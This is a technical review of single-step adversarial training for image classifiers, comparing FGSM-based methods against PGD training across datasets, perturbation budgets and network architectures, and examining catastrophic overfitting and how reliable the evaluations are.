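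These standard errors cover only the variation between seeds. Every run uses the same test images, and a fresh set would shift the results a little. If exactly one of two models withstands the attack on 8% of 10,000 images, the choice of test images adds a standard error of about 0.3 points to the difference between the models. That is more than twice what the seeds contribute to LIET's comparison on CIFAR-10, so LIET's half-point deficit, though clear on this test set, might not be clear on another.

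### Why parity on one dataset may not transfer

NuAT has the highest AutoAttack accuracy of any fast method in the benchmark on CIFAR-10, at 50.10%, so someone who tested only on that dataset would have picked it as the best single-step method. It scores 14.41% on CIFAR-100, lower than plain FGSM training, and 10.20% on Tiny-ImageNet.

NuAT appears to fail differently on the two datasets. On CIFAR-100, the standard deviation across the three runs is 14.39 points for clean accuracy and 3.29 for robust accuracy, so the runs must have ended in very different states. On Tiny-ImageNet, the runs vary much less, but clean accuracy is only 26.63%, little more than half the reference's. About 38% of the correctly classified images are still classified correctly under attack, close to averaged PGD's 41%, so NuAT's main problem there is low accuracy even without an attack.

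Pan's own single-step method uses the same nuclear-norm penalty as NuAT, with its strength set by a weight γ. A weight of 4.0 worked on CIFAR-10, but single runs with it scored 11.20% on CIFAR-100 and 7.80% on Tiny-ImageNet. With a weight of 1.0, the average scores were 26.10% and 20.47%. NuAT may therefore need a different weight for each dataset, and retuning might recover much of its lost accuracy.

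The number of classes could explain why. Let F be the overall size of the matrix of output differences, measured as the square root of the sum of its squared entries. If the matrix has rank r, its nuclear norm lies between F and √r · F, and equals √r · F when the differences spread evenly over r directions. The rank can't exceed the number of classes or the batch size of 128, so the nuclear norm is at most 3.2F for CIFAR-10, 10F for CIFAR-100 and 11.3F for Tiny-ImageNet. If the differences spread evenly, the same weight would penalise the network about three times as heavily on CIFAR-100 as on CIFAR-10. To compensate, a weight of 4.0 would have to fall to about 1.3 on CIFAR-100 and 1.1 on Tiny-ImageNet. Pan chose 1.25 and 1.0. The agreement could be a coincidence, because he tried only a few weights and real differences probably don't spread evenly, but varying the number of classes would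 be an easy way to test the explanation.

GAT fails in yet another way. On the harder datasets, its robust accuracy is well below averaged PGD's, while its clean accuracy is eight to nine points higher. The standard deviations in robust accuracy across runs are below 0.1, so occasional collapse doesn't explain the gap. GAT may be trading robust accuracy for clean accuracy on these datasets, in which case a stronger penalty might restore some of the robustness.

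A good result on CIFAR-10 is weak evidence that a fast method will do well on CIFAR-100 or Tiny-ImageNet. Across all nineteen fast methods, the rank correlation between CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 is 0.56, where 1 would mean an identical order and 0 no relation. Between CIFAR-10 and Tiny-ImageNet it is only 0.34. ELLE, for example, moves from last place on CIFAR-10, where one run probably collapsed, to sixth on Tiny-ImageNet. Pan and Yao write that the rankings are broadly preserved across datasets. This is true near the top if one leaves out NuAT, since LIET, FGSM-PGI and the three methods in the FGSM-UAP family do well on all three datasets.

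### A single-step method that passes the reference

The highest single-step scores come from Pan's base method combined with his reset rule. For each batch of B images, the loss is

loss = CE(z_c, y) + (γ/B) · ‖Z_c − Z_a‖\* + m · ‖z_c − z_a‖²

Here CE is the label-smoothed cross-entropy, and z_c and z_a are the network's logits for an original image and its altered copy. Z_c and Z_a stack these logits for the whole batch, and ‖·‖\* is the nuclear norm. The weights γ and m increase steadily during training. The loss uses the correct label y only with the original image, so only the two penalties train the network to resist perturbations. The nuclear-norm penalty comes from NuAT, and the squared difference adapts an idea from FGSM-PGI.

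Pan used four seeds for each CIFAR dataset and three for Tiny-ImageNet, and followed the benchmark's protocol:

| Dataset | Final γ | Final m | AutoAttack | Difference from averaged PGD | In standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 4.0 | 2.5 | 50.45% | −0.04 | 0.3 |
| CIFAR-100 | 1.25 | 4.5 | 27.15% | +0.25 | 2.5 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 1.0 | 2.5 | 20.47% | +0.70 | 6.2 |

On CIFAR-10, the method matches averaged PGD. On CIFAR-100 it leads, but the 95% interval extends from about 0.15 points behind to 0.65 ahead, and nearly all of that uncertainty comes from having only three PGD runs. On Tiny-ImageNet the lead is too large for seed noise to explain. Under CR, the benchmark's second strong attack, the method leads by 0.33 points on CIFAR-100 and 0.79 on Tiny-ImageNet, so the result doesn't depend on AutoAttack alone.

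The reset rule never triggered in the CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet runs, so any advantage the method has on those datasets comes from the penalties and their weights.

Pan also checked whether his models resist attacks on the same images as other methods do. On 500 validation images, largely the same ones were hard for all the models he compared that had not collapsed, including his own, while a collapsed model showed a different pattern. This is reasonable evidence against gross gradient masking, but it provides little information about the quarter-point lead on CIFAR-100, which corresponds to about one image in 500.

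### How the weights were chosen

Pan says he found the penalty weights through small sweeps. He reports only AutoAttack scores for these sweeps, and his appendix says AutoAttack ran on the full test set. He doesn't say outright which scores decided the weights, but he calls the chosen CIFAR-100 setting the peak of these results and gives no validation scores for the alternatives. He therefore probably chose the weights using test accuracy.

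This matters most on CIFAR-100, where he lists eleven combinations of the two weights. With γ at 1.0 and m at 2.5, the method averaged 26.10%, 0.80 points below averaged PGD. The chosen weights raised it to 27.15%, a lead of 0.25 points, or 25 images in a test set of 10,000. Tuning gained 1.05 points, about four times that lead.

The four runs with the chosen weights all scored between 27.13% and 27.20%, and a run with γ at 1.5 scored 27.12%, so seed luck is not the main concern. The weights may happen to suit these particular test images, and new seeds do not protect against that. The effect may well be small, but the lead is small enough that it could still matter.

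Choosing among settings is less of a concern on Tiny-ImageNet. Pan lists only three combinations and did not adopt the highest-scoring one, which reached 20.69% in a single run with m at 5.0. He reports an average of 20.47% for the one he adopted. Choosing among so few settings is also less likely to produce a lead of 0.70 points.

Choosing the weights on held-out images would avoid the problem but would require more than the 1,000 images that the CIFAR protocol holds out. At a robust accuracy near 30%, the sampling error on 1,000 images is about 1.4 points. Comparing two settings on the same images reduces this error, but probably not enough to detect differences of a few tenths of a point. It would work better to set aside 5,000 or 10,000 images during the sweep and return them to the training set for the final runs.

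Pan took all his baseline scores from the benchmark and retrained none of the models. His method has penalty weights tuned to each dataset, while averaged PGD uses the benchmark's standard settings and neither of the two penalties. The comparison shows that a tuned single-step method with penalties can match or beat ordinary PGD training. Testing whether one step is as good as several would require training a PGD model with the same penalties and tuning their weights just as carefully. GAT's penalty added 3.7 points to N-FGSM in the 2022 experiments, so a multi-step model would probably benefit too.

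The evidence on clean accuracy is also incomplete. Pan's paper reports it only for CIFAR-10, where the four runs average 79.7%, 2.7 points below averaged PGD, and not for the other two datasets, where the method leads. Robust accuracy alone can miss a large drop in clean accuracy, such as LIET's seven-point loss on CIFAR-100.

### Cost

Pan's method takes roughly half as long as PGD training, but at 1.05 hours per run it is slower than the strongest of the other fast methods, which take 0.7 to 0.8 hours. Part of the extra time comes from a third forward pass, because both penalties use the network's output on the original image. Pan tried several ways to avoid this pass, but none worked as well.

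The time saving disappears if the user has to repeat the search for weights. On CIFAR-100, Pan lists 21 runs with combinations of weights that he did not adopt. At 1.05 hours each, they would take 22 hours, enough for 11 runs of PGD training. PGD may therefore take less time overall for someone who needs a single model for a new dataset, though anyone training many models on one dataset can spread the search time over all of them.

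### Who produced the results

Pan co-developed the benchmark, LIET and the CR attack, and is the sole author of the method that passes the reference. The comparisons share a codebase and judgements about tuning, so a mistake in either could affect all of them. Pan's several roles are no reason to doubt the figures, and he has been open about failed runs and how few seeds he used. FGSM-PGI comes from a different research group, but its scores here come from the benchmark's reimplementation.

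De Jorge and colleagues, working independently of Pan, also found that N-FGSM scored below the best PGD model on both CIFAR datasets. The 2.1-point gap they found on CIFAR-100 is close to the benchmark's 2.0, although the attacks and recipes differ. Their paper predates LIET and Pan's method, so it cannot confirm the scores that matter most to the claim of parity.

At the benchmark's speed, replicating those scores on CIFAR-10 with three runs each of LIET and averaged PGD would take only about eight hours in total. A group that wrote its own code from the published descriptions would provide a stronger check than one that reran the public code, because rerunning it would reproduce any errors. For Pan's method, Tiny-ImageNet is the most useful place to start, because the lead there is the largest and the least likely to come from tuning on the test set.

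## How the gap grows with the perturbation budget

The best evidence that single-step training matches multi-step training comes from a budget of 8/255. At larger budgets, single-step training falls behind. De Jorge and colleagues measured this gap most clearly, repeating their comparison at eight budgets from 2/255 to 16/255. They used the same recipe as at 8/255 (PreActResNet-18, 30 epochs on CIFAR-10, three seeds) and tested each model with PGD-50-10 at its training budget.

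### CIFAR-10 from 2/255 to 16/255

| Budget | N-FGSM: clean | N-FGSM: robust | PGD-10: clean | PGD-10: robust | Gap in points | Gap as a share of PGD-10's robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 91.48% | 79.43% | 91.25% | 79.47% | 0.04 | 0.1% |
| 4/255 | 88.44% | 67.09% | 88.34% | 68.29% | 1.20 | 1.8% |
| 8/255 | 80.58% | 48.12% | 80.71% | 51.33% | 3.21 | 6.3% |
| 12/255 | 71.46% | 36.43% | 71.24% | 39.93% | 3.50 | 8.8% |
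| 16/255 | 63.18% | 27.67% | 62.11% | 32.22% | 4.55 | 14.1% |

At 2/255 the two methods perform equally well. Even plain FGSM training reaches 79.35% there, so the extra steps don't help. At 4/255 PGD-10 leads by 1.2 points, which is at least four standard errors, so the gap appears well below the standard budget. Clean accuracies stay within a quarter of a point of each other up to 12/255. At 16/255 N-FGSM's is about one point higher, which may explain a small part of the robustness gap there.

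The gap grows by 3.2 percentage points between 2/255 and 8/255 and by another 1.3 points between 8/255 and 16/255, though the second increase is less than two standard errors. As a share of the reference's robust accuracy, however, the gap more than doubles between 8/255 and 16/255, because that accuracy is lower at 16/255.

A third measure is the budget at which PGD-10 training would have the same robust accuracy as N-FGSM. Interpolating between the measured budgets gives about 4.3/255 for N-FGSM at 4/255, 9.0/255 at 8/255 and 13.8/255 at 12/255. At 14/255, N-FGSM scores 32.11%, almost exactly what PGD-10 scores at 16/255. So the extra steps are worth about 1/255 of budget at the standard 8/255 and 2/255 near the top of the range. By this measure, the gap grows fairly steadily, although the PGD-10 model at the higher budget has lower clean accuracy.

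The PGD-10 reference also has fewer steps left to correct its direction as the budget grows. At 8/255, reaching the boundary takes four of its ten steps, which leaves six. At 16/255, it takes eight, which leaves two. A reference with more steps might do better at 16/255, so the 4.55-point gap could be an underestimate.

Teymourian and colleagues independently trained N-FGSM at four of these budgets and tested it with a weaker attack, PGD-10. Robust accuracy was 66.4% at 4/255, 48.7% at 8/255, 37.5% at 12/255 and 29.2% at 16/255, in each case within 1.6 points of the earlier single-step result. They trained no multi-step model for this comparison, so the multi-step results in the sweep still come from one paper.

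De Jorge and colleagues also trained models with N-FGSM at 20/255 and 24/255. Training did not collapse, but robust accuracy fell to 20.6% and then 15.3%, and clean accuracy fell to 51.6% and then 40.2%. A network that gave the same answer for every image would score 10% on both. They argue that budgets this large are of little practical interest until methods improve, and that even 16/255 reduces accuracy too much for most applications. That seems fair, since the PGD-10 model at 16/255 misclassifies 38% of clean images. Someone who only needs robustness at 8/255 can treat the results at larger budgets as a stress test of single-step training.

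### CIFAR-100 and SVHN

The other two datasets behave very differently from each other. This table gives accuracy under PGD-50-10, again with the same budget for training and testing:

| Budget | CIFAR-100: N-FGSM | CIFAR-100: PGD-10 | Gap | SVHN: N-FGSM | SVHN: PGD-10 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 51.02% | 51.51% | 0.49 | 86.44% | 86.94% | 0.50 |
| 4/255 | 39.50% | 40.59% | 1.09 | 72.53% | 74.76% | 2.23 |
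| 6/255 | 32.06% | 33.65% | 1.59 | 58.42% | 63.90% | 5.48 |
| 8/255 | 26.46% | 28.55% | 2.09 | 45.63% | 53.95% | 8.32 |
| 10/255 | 22.23% | 24.17% | 1.94 | 33.96% | 44.91% | 10.95 |
| 12/255 | 18.95% | 21.20% | 2.25 | 26.13% | 37.65% | 11.52 |
| 14/255 | 16.33% | 18.72% | 2.39 | – | – | – |
| 16/255 | 14.34% | 16.59% | 2.25 | – | – | – |

On CIFAR-100, the gap in percentage points hardly changes above 8/255, and N-FGSM would fall within a 2.5-point margin at every budget in the table. But at 16/255, the 2.25-point gap is 14% of the reference's robust accuracy, the same share as on CIFAR-10. A sweep over budgets should therefore state the margin as a share of the reference's accuracy, or at least report both figures.

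On SVHN, the gap is too large to count as a match under any reasonable margin. At 12/255, N-FGSM's robust accuracy is 31% lower than PGD-10's in relative terms. This understates the difference, because the digit 1 is so common in SVHN that a network that always predicts it would score nearly 20%. N-FGSM scores about six points above that baseline, while PGD-10 scores about 18 points above it. PGD-10 training at 12/255 even gives higher robust accuracy than N-FGSM at 10/255. De Jorge and colleagues also had to raise N-FGSM's noise from 2ε to 3ε at 12/255.

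The gap also depends on the budget when the limit is on the perturbation's Euclidean length (the square root of the sum of its squared entries) instead of its largest entry. In *Fast Training of Deep Neural Networks Robust to Adversarial Perturbations*, Goodwin, Brown and Helus (2020) trained CIFAR-10 networks at a fixed length of 1.0 with one step or seven, then attacked both at a range of lengths with 20-step PGD and ten restarts. The one-step model was more accurate under small perturbations and the seven-step model under large ones.

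Unlike the sweep, this experiment kept the training budget fixed, so it measures something slightly different. The single-step model behaves like a model trained at a smaller budget, and whether it looks more robust than the multi-step model depends on the test budget. A paper that tests only at small budgets could therefore report that single-step training is better, even if it would be worse at a larger budget.

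### Where training collapses

In 2020, RS-FGSM seemed to have solved collapse, because Wong and colleagues had found it stable at 8/255 with their recommended step. Later that year Andriushchenko and Flammarion showed that it still collapses at larger budgets. Their remedy was GradAlign, which kept FGSM training stable in the settings they tried and made large budgets a standard part of testing single-step methods. The 2022 sweep shows how widely stability varies. The table gives the smallest tested budget at which at least one of three runs collapsed, judging from the averages and standard deviations that de Jorge and colleagues report:

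| Training | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 8/255 | 6/255 | 4/255 |
| RS-FGSM | 10/255 | 8/255 | 6/255 |
| "Free" training | 12/255 | 12/255 | 8/255 |
| MultiGrad | 14/255 | 12/255 | 6/255 |
| PGD-2 | 14/255 | 14/255 | 8/255 |
| GradAlign, N-FGSM, PGD-10 | none up to 16/255 | none up to 16/255 | none up to 12/255 |

MultiGrad measures the gradient at three random points before taking its single step. For RS-FGSM on CIFAR-10, the paper's text says training already fails at 8/255, but the detailed results show 46.08% at 8/255 and 0.0% at 10/255.

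PGD-2 is a good compromise between N-FGSM and PGD-10 until the perturbation budget grows large enough that some runs collapse. At 12/255 on CIFAR-10 it reaches 38.13%, about halfway between the other two. At 14/255 its average falls to 22.89% with a standard deviation of 15.26, which fits two successful runs above 30% and one that collapsed, so a single run at this budget would probably have looked fine. At 16/255 the average is 9.60%, which fits one successful run and two collapses.

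Preventing collapse does not close the gap. When de Jorge and colleagues reran GradAlign on CIFAR-10, it stayed stable up to 16/255. But it scored 34.51% at 12/255 and 26.64% at 16/255, more than five points behind PGD-10 at both budgets and slightly behind N-FGSM. The stability may also depend on the training recipe, since all three GradAlign runs collapsed when Zhao and colleagues trained at 16/255 with a different recipe.

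ZeroGrad is a more extreme case. It sets the smallest entries of the gradient to zero, so the gradient step does not change those pixels. It never collapsed on CIFAR-10, yet at 16/255 its robust accuracy was only 13.06%, 19 points lower than PGD-10's, while its clean accuracy was 75.42%, 13 points higher. SSAT, which trains on the shortest perturbation that fools the network, was more extreme still. Its robust accuracy fell from 33.0% at 8/255 to 1.9% at 16/255, while its clean accuracy rose from 89.0% to 90.5%.

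PGD-10's clean accuracy fell from 80.7% to 62.1% over the same range. If clean accuracy barely falls as the training budget doubles, the network is most likely training on perturbations much weaker than the budget allows.

### Why one long step can fall short

De Jorge and colleagues partly explain the growing gap by noting that a larger budget gives the attacker a much larger space to search, which PGD can explore more thoroughly with more steps. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so doubling the budget multiplies the volume of allowed perturbations by 2³⁰⁷². But volume alone cannot explain the gap, because one step finds the maximum of a linear loss at any budget. Extra steps help only if the loss curves enough for the gradient at the starting point to give the wrong distance or direction.

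A made-up loss for a single pixel shows how the distance can go wrong. It is an illustration and does not come from a trained network. Let d be the change to the pixel in units of 1/255, and let the rise in the loss be

L(d) = d − 0.05d²

The slope is 1 − 0.1d, so the loss rises to 5.0 at d = 10 and falls after that. FGSM computes a positive slope at d = 0 and moves by the whole budget. PGD-10 takes steps of 2 and recomputes the slope before each one.

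| Budget | Loss after one full step | Loss after steps of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| 8 | 4.8 | 4.8 |
| 12 | 4.8 | 5.0 |
| 16 | 3.2 | 5.0 |
| 20 | 0.0 | 5.0 |
| 24 | −4.8 | 5.0 |

At a budget of 8, one full step reaches the highest loss within the budget. At 16, it overshoots the peak and ends at a loss of 3.2, while the small steps stop at 10, where the slope is zero. Single-step training on this loss with a budget of 16 would produce an example no harder than with a budget of 4. For budgets above 10, the gap is 0.05(ε − 10)², so it grows with the square of the overshoot.

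At a budget of 24, the step ends at a point where the loss is lower than at the original image. Real networks produce such examples too. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) calls them abnormal adversarial examples and reports that a few appear during single-step training before the training collapses.

Li and Yu (2022), in *Stable and Efficient Adversarial Training through Local Linearization*, measured curvature as the difference between the actual loss after the attack and the loss predicted from the gradient at the original image. In the one-pixel example, this difference is 0.05ε², so it quadruples from 3.2 to 12.8 when the budget doubles from 8 to 16. On CIFAR-10, the difference jumped at the moment of collapse in FGSM training but stayed negligible throughout training with TRADES, a multi-step method. Like Kim and colleagues,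 Li and Yu conclude that after collapse the full step is no longer the most damaging one in its direction. The jump in curvature coincided with collapse, which does not establish that one caused the other.

### Why a shorter step is not enough

In the one-pixel example, a single step of 10 would fix everything. With two pixels this may no longer work, because moving one pixel can change which way the other should go. Another made-up loss shows the problem:

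L(d₁, d₂) = d₁ + 0.25d₂ − 0.05d₁d₂

At the original image both slopes are positive, so FGSM increases both pixels. But the slope for the second pixel is 0.25 − 0.05d₁, which turns negative once d₁ passes 5. With a budget of 4 this does not matter and FGSM finds the maximum, 4.2. With a budget of 16:

| Attack | Ends at (d₁, d₂) | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM, full step | (16, 16) | 7.2 |
| One step of the best length in the FGSM direction | (12.5, 12.5) | 7.8 |
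| Ten steps of 2 | (16, −8) | 20.4 |
| True maximum | (16, −16) | 24.8 |

Choosing the best length for the single step gains almost nothing, because its direction is wrong. The ten small steps start in the same direction, but after three of them the second slope has changed sign and the attack turns. The ten steps still end before the attack reaches the maximum, which is the concern about using PGD-10 as the reference at 16/255.

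SORA, the adaptive-step method of Teymourian and colleagues, avoided collapse at 16/255. Its clean accuracy was 67.7%, compared with 61.2% for N-FGSM, but its accuracy under PGD-10 was 27.1%, two points lower than N-FGSM's. At 12/255, the two methods were equally accurate under attack, and SORA again had higher clean accuracy. Adapting the step length therefore changes the balance between clean and robust accuracy without clearly improving on N-FGSM.

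De Jorge and colleagues used a cruder method, multiplying each entry of the RS-FGSM perturbation by a random number between 0 and 1. This avoided collapse at every budget and gave better results than SSAT's search over several distances, which suggests that finding the right distance isn't what matters most at large budgets.

### Step length and the collapse of PGD-2

The one-pixel example also suggests why PGD-2 fails at large budgets. Each of its steps is half the budget. With a budget of 16, the first step reaches 8, where the slope is still positive, so the second step continues to 16 and the loss is 3.2, the same as for FGSM. The second gradient measurement doesn't help because it is also taken before the peak, and the step that follows overshoots it.

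The collapse budgets are consistent with this. On CIFAR-10, FGSM first collapses with a step of 8/255, and PGD-2 with steps of 7/255. On CIFAR-100 the step lengths are 6/255 and 7/255, and on SVHN both are 4/255. PGD-10 uses steps of 2/255, which are shorter than all of these. The match could be a coincidence, since there are only three datasets and the budgets are 2/255 apart. N-FGSM is an exception, because it takes a full step of 16/255 without collapsing, so noise must matter as well as step length.

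If step length does decide when multi-step training collapses, training with four steps of 4/255 might be stable on both CIFAR datasets. Those steps would cover a budget of 16/255 with less than half the computation of PGD-10. De Jorge and colleagues did not test any number of steps between two and ten.

Overshooting explains the collapse of FGSM better than it explains why N-FGSM trails PGD-10. De Jorge and colleagues plotted the loss around a test image and found it strongly curved after FGSM or RS-FGSM training, but nearly linear after N-FGSM training. When the loss is nearly linear, one step should find a perturbation almost as strong as ten steps would. However, these plots cover only a small slice of the possible perturbations, so they may miss curvature in other directions.

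A direct test would be to divide the rise in loss from FGSM by the rise from PGD-50, for N-FGSM models trained at 8/255 and at 16/255. If the ratio falls as the budget grows, a single step is falling further short of the maximum. If it stays close to 1, the gap must have another cause, and the noise is a plausible one. The amount of noise hardly matters at 8/255, where robust accuracy was 47.9% with noise of half the budget, 48.2% with noise equal to the budget and 48.1% with noise of twice the budget. At 16/255, however, the default noise can change a pixel by 32/255, an eighth of the whole brightness range.

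### Adding a penalty

At 8/255, adding GAT's penalty to N-FGSM brought it level with PGD-10 on robust accuracy. De Jorge and colleagues ran the same combination at the other budgets, again with PGD-50-10 as the test:

| Budget | N-FGSM with GAT's penalty: clean | N-FGSM with GAT's penalty: robust | PGD-10: clean | PGD-10: robust | Difference in robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 84.84% | 69.50% | 88.34% | 68.29% | +1.21 |
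| 8/255 | 78.28% | 51.80% | 80.71% | 51.33% | +0.47 |
| 10/255 | 75.66% | 44.97% | 76.13% | 45.02% | −0.05 |
| 12/255 | 73.56% | 38.71% | 71.24% | 39.93% | −1.22 |
| 14/255 | 70.84% | 32.71% | 66.70% | 36.02% | −3.31 |
| 16/255 | 65.48% | 27.87% | 62.11% | 32.22% | −4.35 |

Among the budgets tested above 2/255, single-step training comes closest to matching multi-step training at 10/255. Robust accuracy is equal and clean accuracy is only half a point lower, so single-step training doesn't achieve this robustness by sacrificing much clean accuracy. Since 10/255 is larger than the usual budget of 8/255, this result is evidence that single-step training doesn't necessarily fail above the standard budget.

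The GAT penalty adds 3.7 points to N-FGSM's robust accuracy at 8/255 and 3.4 at 10/255, but only 0.2 at 16/255. It was designed for moderate budgets around 8/255, and a weight that suits 8/255 may be wrong for 16/255. Retuning the weight at 16/255 would be an easy way to test this.

The penalised model has 3.4 points more clean accuracy than PGD-10 at 16/255, some of which might be traded for robustness. N-FGSM with NuAT's penalty reached 29.19% robust accuracy at 16/255, 1.3 points more than with GAT's, but its clean accuracy was 12.7 points lower. At that rate, giving up 3.4 points of clean accuracy would gain about a third of a point of robust accuracy, far less than the 4.35 points needed. Comparing two different penalties gives only a crude estimate, but it would have to be too low by a factor of twelve to change the conclusion.

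Neither the GAT penalty nor the NuAT penalty is a substitute for N-FGSM's noise. In their original single-step form, without N-FGSM, GAT fell to 14.9% at 12/255 and 1.3% at 16/255, and NuAT fell to 17.5% and 3.3%. The runs had begun to diverge by 12/255, where the standard deviation was about nine points for each method.

As at 8/255, the PGD-10 reference was trained without a penalty, so the match at 10/255 might not hold if PGD-10 had one too. Training PGD-10 with GAT's penalty would be especially informative at 16/255. If the penalty doesn't help PGD-10 there either, the problem is probably the penalty. If it does help, the problem is more likely the single step.

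### AutoAttack at large budgets

All the comparisons with PGD-10 training in this sweep use a PGD attack, and PGD becomes less reliable as the budget grows. De Jorge and colleagues also ran AutoAttack on N-FGSM and GradAlign on CIFAR-10:

| Budget | N-FGSM: PGD-50-10 | N-FGSM: AutoAttack | Drop | GradAlign: PGD-50-10 | GradAlign: AutoAttack | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 67.09% | 66.06% | 1.0 | 67.13% | 65.65% | 1.5 |
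| 8/255 | 48.12% | 44.36% | 3.8 | 48.14% | 44.11% | 4.0 |
| 12/255 | 36.43% | 30.45% | 6.0 | 34.51% | 28.66% | 5.9 |
| 16/255 | 27.67% | 19.00% | 8.7 | 26.64% | 18.40% | 8.2 |

At 16/255, AutoAttack reduces N-FGSM's apparent robustness by 8.7 points, or nearly a third. The clean accuracies in the two sets of results differ slightly (62.86% and 63.18% for N-FGSM at 16/255), so the models may come from separate training runs, but that difference is too small to explain the drop.

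De Jorge and colleagues observe the same pattern under AutoAttack as under PGD and take this as evidence that their results are general. The AutoAttack results support their ranking of single-step methods, since N-FGSM does as well as GradAlign or better at the larger budgets, but they don't measure the gap to multi-step training because they include no result for PGD-10.

Parity at 16/255 would require PGD-10's accuracy to fall from 32.2% to about 19% under AutoAttack. That drop of 13.2 points would be about 1.5 times N-FGSM's, which seems unlikely. At 8/255, every fast method in Pan and Yao's benchmark lost more accuracy between PGD-50 and AutoAttack than either PGD-trained model did. Similarly, in Li and Yu's measurements at 8/255, the PGD-7 model lost 0.5 points between PGD-50-10 and AutoAttack, while the RS-FGSM model lost 3.6 and the GradAlign model 2.7. Their PGD-7 model is weak, with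 only 43.9% accuracy under PGD-50-10, so a stronger reference model may not show a drop of the same size.

The size of the gap is much less certain than its direction. At 16/255, it could be well above or below the 4.55 points measured with PGD. If AutoAttack removed the same share of accuracy from PGD-10 as from N-FGSM, PGD-10 would score about 22% and the gap would shrink to 3.1 points. If it removed half as many points from PGD-10 as from N-FGSM, PGD-10 would score about 28% and the gap would widen to 8.9 points.

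More recent papers report results at these budgets only for single-step methods. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) reports 30.17% accuracy for N-FGSM under AutoAttack at 12/255 on a larger network, close to the 30.45% from 2022. Its proposed method, lᵖ-FGSM, adapts the norm that shapes the single step, adds no noise, and reached 32.13%, about two points higher. The comparison covers four single-step methods and no multi-step ones. Teymourian and colleagues also compare only fast methods across budgets, and they use a PGD attack. None of these papers compares single-step and multi-step models under AutoAttack at 12/255 or 16/255. Such a comparison may have been published elsewhere, but until one is found, claims of parity at these budgets lack an adequate test.

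That test would take roughly six hours on one machine at the speed of Pan and Yao's benchmark. Training three N-FGSM and three PGD-10 models on CIFAR-10 for 30 epochs each would take about 60 million forward-backward passes. AutoAttack at 16/255 would need at most about as many again, because so few images would still be classified correctly after the early attacks. Adding GAT's penalty to both methods would roughly double the time and show whether the match at 10/255 holds under a stronger attack and against a fairer reference.

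## Whether the results carry over to other architectures and larger images

Nearly all the comparisons so far use ResNet-18 or PreActResNet-18 on images of at most 64 × 64 pixels. On other convolutional networks, the gap between single-step and multi-step training changes little at most budgets, but the budget at which single-step training collapses can change a lot.

### A wider network and an older one

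De Jorge and colleagues repeated their sweep over budgets with WideResNet-28-10, which has 28 layers and is ten times as wide as a standard ResNet. The table gives CIFAR-10 accuracy under PGD-50-10 at the training budget, with the gap on PreActResNet-18 for comparison:

| Budget | WideResNet: N-FGSM | WideResNet: PGD-10 | Gap | Gap on PreActResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 81.43% | 81.18% | −0.25 | 0.04 |
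| 4/255 | 69.11% | 70.34% | 1.23 | 1.20 |
| 8/255 | 49.53% | 52.58% | 3.05 | 3.21 |
| 12/255 | 36.85% | 40.44% | 3.59 | 3.50 |
| 14/255 | 31.66% | 35.98% | 4.32 | 3.91 |
| 16/255 | 25.01% | 32.50% | 7.49 | 4.55 |

Up to 12/255, the gap in robust accuracy between N-FGSM and PGD-10 is the same on both networks to within 0.3 points. N-FGSM compares slightly less well with PGD-10 on the WideResNet, however, because its clean accuracy is 1.2 points lower at 8/255 and 1.9 points lower at 12/255. On PreActResNet-18, the two methods' clean accuracies are almost equal.

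A wider network does not make up for training with a single step. At 8/255, the extra width adds 1.4 points to N-FGSM's robust accuracy and about as much to PGD-10's. N-FGSM on the WideResNet is still 1.8 points behind PGD-10 on the much smaller PreActResNet-18.

On CIFAR-100, N-FGSM trails PGD-10 on the WideResNet by 1.2 points at 8/255 and 2.5 at 16/255, compared with 2.1 and 2.3 on PreActResNet-18. On SVHN, the true gap on the WideResNet is unknown, because the tables probably report the same PGD-10 runs for both networks. N-FGSM's robust accuracy at 8/255 falls from 45.6% on PreActResNet-18 to 40.5% on the WideResNet, but the PGD-10 figures are nearly identical. At 8/255, PGD-10's clean accuracy, robust accuracy and both standard deviations match to the last digit, which would not happen with separate runs on different networks.

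Collapse depends much more on the network. De Jorge and colleagues also trained VGG-16, an older convolutional network without the shortcut connections of a ResNet. These are the CIFAR-10 results for all three networks, again under PGD-50-10:

| Network | Smallest budget at which FGSM collapsed | FGSM at 8/255 | RS-FGSM at 8/255 | N-FGSM at 8/255 | PGD-10 at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 10/255 | 44.0% | – | 44.3% | – |
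| PreActResNet-18 | 8/255 | 0.0% | 46.1% | 48.1% | 51.3% |
| WideResNet-28-10 | 6/255 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 49.5% | 52.6% |

At 8/255, plain FGSM training is stable on VGG-16 and only 0.3 points behind N-FGSM, so N-FGSM adds little there. RS-FGSM is stable on PreActResNet-18 at the same budget but scores 0% on the WideResNet. A claim that a method is stable at a given budget should therefore name the network as well as the dataset.

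The evidence from VGG-16 is weak. Most of its standard deviations are zero or nearly zero, which would be surprising for runs with different seeds, so the later collapse may have been observed in only one run per budget. There is also no multi-step model for VGG-16, so the results do not show how far either single-step method is from matching multi-step training. Wider networks do not always collapse sooner. On SVHN, MultiGrad training first collapsed at 6/255 on PreActResNet-18 and at 8/255 on the WideResNet.

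The WideResNet results are also evidence against step length as the main cause of collapse. On CIFAR-10, some FGSM runs collapsed with a step of 6/255, but PGD-2 was stable at a budget of 12/255, where each of its steps is also 6/255. PGD-2 first collapsed at a budget of 14/255, as it had on PreActResNet-18. Recomputing the gradient after the first step seems to give some protection against collapse, even when the steps are no shorter.

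### Retuning on a new network

N-FGSM's default settings worked on the WideResNet in all but three cases. At 16/255 on CIFAR-10, de Jorge and colleagues had to double the noise to 4ε. Together with the gradient step, this noise can move a pixel by 80/255, nearly a third of the brightness range. Clean accuracy was 56.7%, compared with 64.2% for PGD-10 and 63.2% for N-FGSM on PreActResNet-18, so the extra noise is a likely reason the gap suddenly widens at this budget.

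The other two cases were SVHN at 10/255 and 12/255, where shortening the gradient step to 8/255 worked better than adding noise. On PreActResNet-18, the remedy at 12/255 had been more noise. Settings recommended for one network would therefore have been a poor guide to the other, even with the same method, dataset and budget.

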